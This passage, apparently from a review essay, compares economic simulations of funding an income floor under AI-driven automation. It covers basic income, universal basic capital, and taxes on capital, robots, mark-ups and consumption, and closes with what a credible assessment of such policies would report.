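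The result depends heavily on the assumption that workers cannot own capital. If they held shares, they would receive part of the gain from the tax cut directly, which is an argument for combining lower capital taxes with UBC. The model also stops well short of full automation. In the draft, labour still receives about 45 per cent of income at the end of the simulation, so faster investment raises wages.

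### Companies that can leave, and companies with market power

How a government funds an income floor can matter more than the floor itself. *Simulating the Global Effect of Transformative AI* (Benzell and Ye, 2024) models 17 regions of the world, with people who are born, work, save, retire and die. In its main scenario, automation speeds up tenfold and capital's share of American income rises from 34 to 60 per cent by 2060. Benzell and Ye then add a UBI of 5,000 dollars a year on top of existing benefits. If a progressive income tax or a tax on spending pays for it, the poorer three-quarters of Americans are considerably better off, and output in 2050 is 2 to 3 per cent lower. If the United States alone raises its corporate tax to pay for it, every group is worse off, because companies move abroad.

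Benzell and Ye also find that a form of UBC lowers output in the long run, by 0.5 per cent in 2050 and 5 per cent in 2100. Their scheme is very different from the equal stake that Growiec and colleagues have in mind. It pays most people under 35 a subsidy of 500 dollars a year and uses tax penalties to make each of them save about 50,000 dollars by 2030. Most of the extra saving flows abroad, and the taxes that fund the subsidy discourage work. A 5 per cent loss seven decades after the scheme ends is surprisingly large, and the result is weak evidence about the effects of giving citizens shares.

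In *For the Benefit of All*, International Monetary Fund economists Berg, Bounader and colleagues (2021) compare taxes on capital income, wealth, consumption, robots and mark-ups, the amounts by which companies' prices exceed their costs. Taxing productive capital is expensive in the long run. Taxing robots reduces inequality but eventually lowers income a lot. Both taxes do less economic harm if automation itself raises mark-ups. Companies with market power produce too little, so a tax that discourages them from gaining more market power offsets some of its own harm.

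*For the Benefit of All* (Nakatani, Berg and colleagues, 2022), a later version with the same title, finds that a tax on mark-ups works better than the other taxes in the short and medium term. Taxes on capital income and wealth help only low-skilled workers and leave skilled workers and owners with less. A consumption tax does little harm to the economy but also redistributes little. This conflicts with Korinek and Lockwood's preference for taxing spending first, perhaps partly because they allow very high rates and count the one-time loss that a new spending tax imposes on existing fortunes.

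### Where the disagreements come from

| Study | How far automation goes | Main result | Assumption that matters most |
|---|---|---|---|
| D’Alessandro and colleagues | Labour share still 62% in 2050 | A job guarantee with a wealth tax cuts the income Gini from 0.352 to 0.290 | Spending determines output |
| Wossnig | Machines do about 95% of tasks | A wealth tax cuts the wealth Gini from 0.63 to 0.15 | Unequal returns, centuries of unchanged policy |
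| Growiec and colleagues | Partial or full | UBC and capital taxes keep working, a token tax does not | Software is abundant and hardware is scarce |
| *Optimal taxes and basic income during an episode of automation* | Partial | Workers gain 0.7%, owners 21.6% | Workers own no capital |
| Benzell and Ye | Capital share of 60% by 2060 | A small UBI helps the poorer three-quarters if companies do not pay for it | Companies can move abroad |
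| Berg and colleagues | Partial, with lower demand for unskilled work | Taxes on robots and mark-ups do less harm than usual | Automation increases market power |

Some of these conflicts are only apparent. Benzell and Ye's UBI costs about 5 per cent of output, whereas the one in Daruich and Fernández's model costs 18 per cent at first and contributes to a one-fifth fall in output. The two studies differ much more in the size of the payment than in the cost of each dollar.

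Others are disagreements about how economies work. In EUROGREEN, moving money from rich to poor raises spending, and firms produce more to meet it. In Daruich and Fernández's model, taxing people to pay for a UBI lowers saving, so firms have fewer machines. Both can be true at different times, because extra spending raises output when machines stand idle, but an economy needs more saving to grow when every machine is in use. Under full automation, the second case would be more common if the supply of chips and electricity limited production.

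### What a credible assessment would report

A credible assessment needs a separate counterfactual for each kind of automation. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach, repeating its scenarios for substantial and extreme change under different assumptions about the supply of capital and how easily wages fall. Keeping today's policies in the counterfactual is difficult. When Benzell and Ye tried to simulate a capital share of 90 per cent, they found that tax revenue no longer matched governments' existing plans. Some poorer countries could not pay for the welfare they had promised, because investors had moved their money to countries that were automating. Later, governments collected far more tax than they had plans to spend. An assessment has to state which of those plans would change.

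Simulations of a single country also need to account for the rest of the world. In *The Global Transition*, Benzell, Kotlikoff and Ye (2026) estimate that if the capital share grew ten times as fast, the United States would produce 25.3 per cent of world output in 2100 and China 16.9 per cent. The same package would have very different tax bases in the two countries.

Ranges are more useful than single figures, particularly when they show which conclusions hold under different assumptions. In the invented automated economy, the full package gave the bottom half of the population an income of 28.2, or 19.8 if half of capital income escaped tax. If the package also shrank the economy by 30 per cent and every income fell in proportion, the bottom half would have between 13.9 and 19.7, still at least about twice the 7 they have without it. The middle group would have between 23.1 and 26.0, less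 than the 27.5 they have without it. The package therefore helps the bottom half under all of these assumptions, but helps the middle only if the loss of output stays below about 26 per cent, or 17 per cent with avoidance. Counting today's pensions and benefits would raise the incomes without the package and make it look less generous.

An assessment should also follow people through the transition, because a model that compares only the start and the end would miss a reason to tax automation. Someone who loses a job at 50 may die before the economy settles into its new state. *Optimal Gradualism* (Lehr and Restrepo, 2024) shows that a government should tax a disruptive new technology for a while and then phase the tax out, even if the technology eventually makes everyone better off. The tax should be higher when displaced workers have to cut their spending sharply. Beraja and Zorzi (2023)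 reach a similar result for automation, without giving any weight to equality. Displaced workers cannot easily borrow against their future wages, so they value income now far more than the firms that replace them do, and firms automate too fast.

Results should also cover both income and wealth, and researchers should run every tax separately as well as in the package.

Researchers can test a model on reforms that have already happened. They could simulate France's move to a 35-hour week in EUROGREEN and compare the predicted number of jobs with the actual number, or check whether Wossnig's model reproduces the emigration that followed Norway's tax rise in 2022. A model that passed such a test could still be wrong about an economy where machines do most of the work, but one that failed would need correcting before anyone used it to choose a tax rate.
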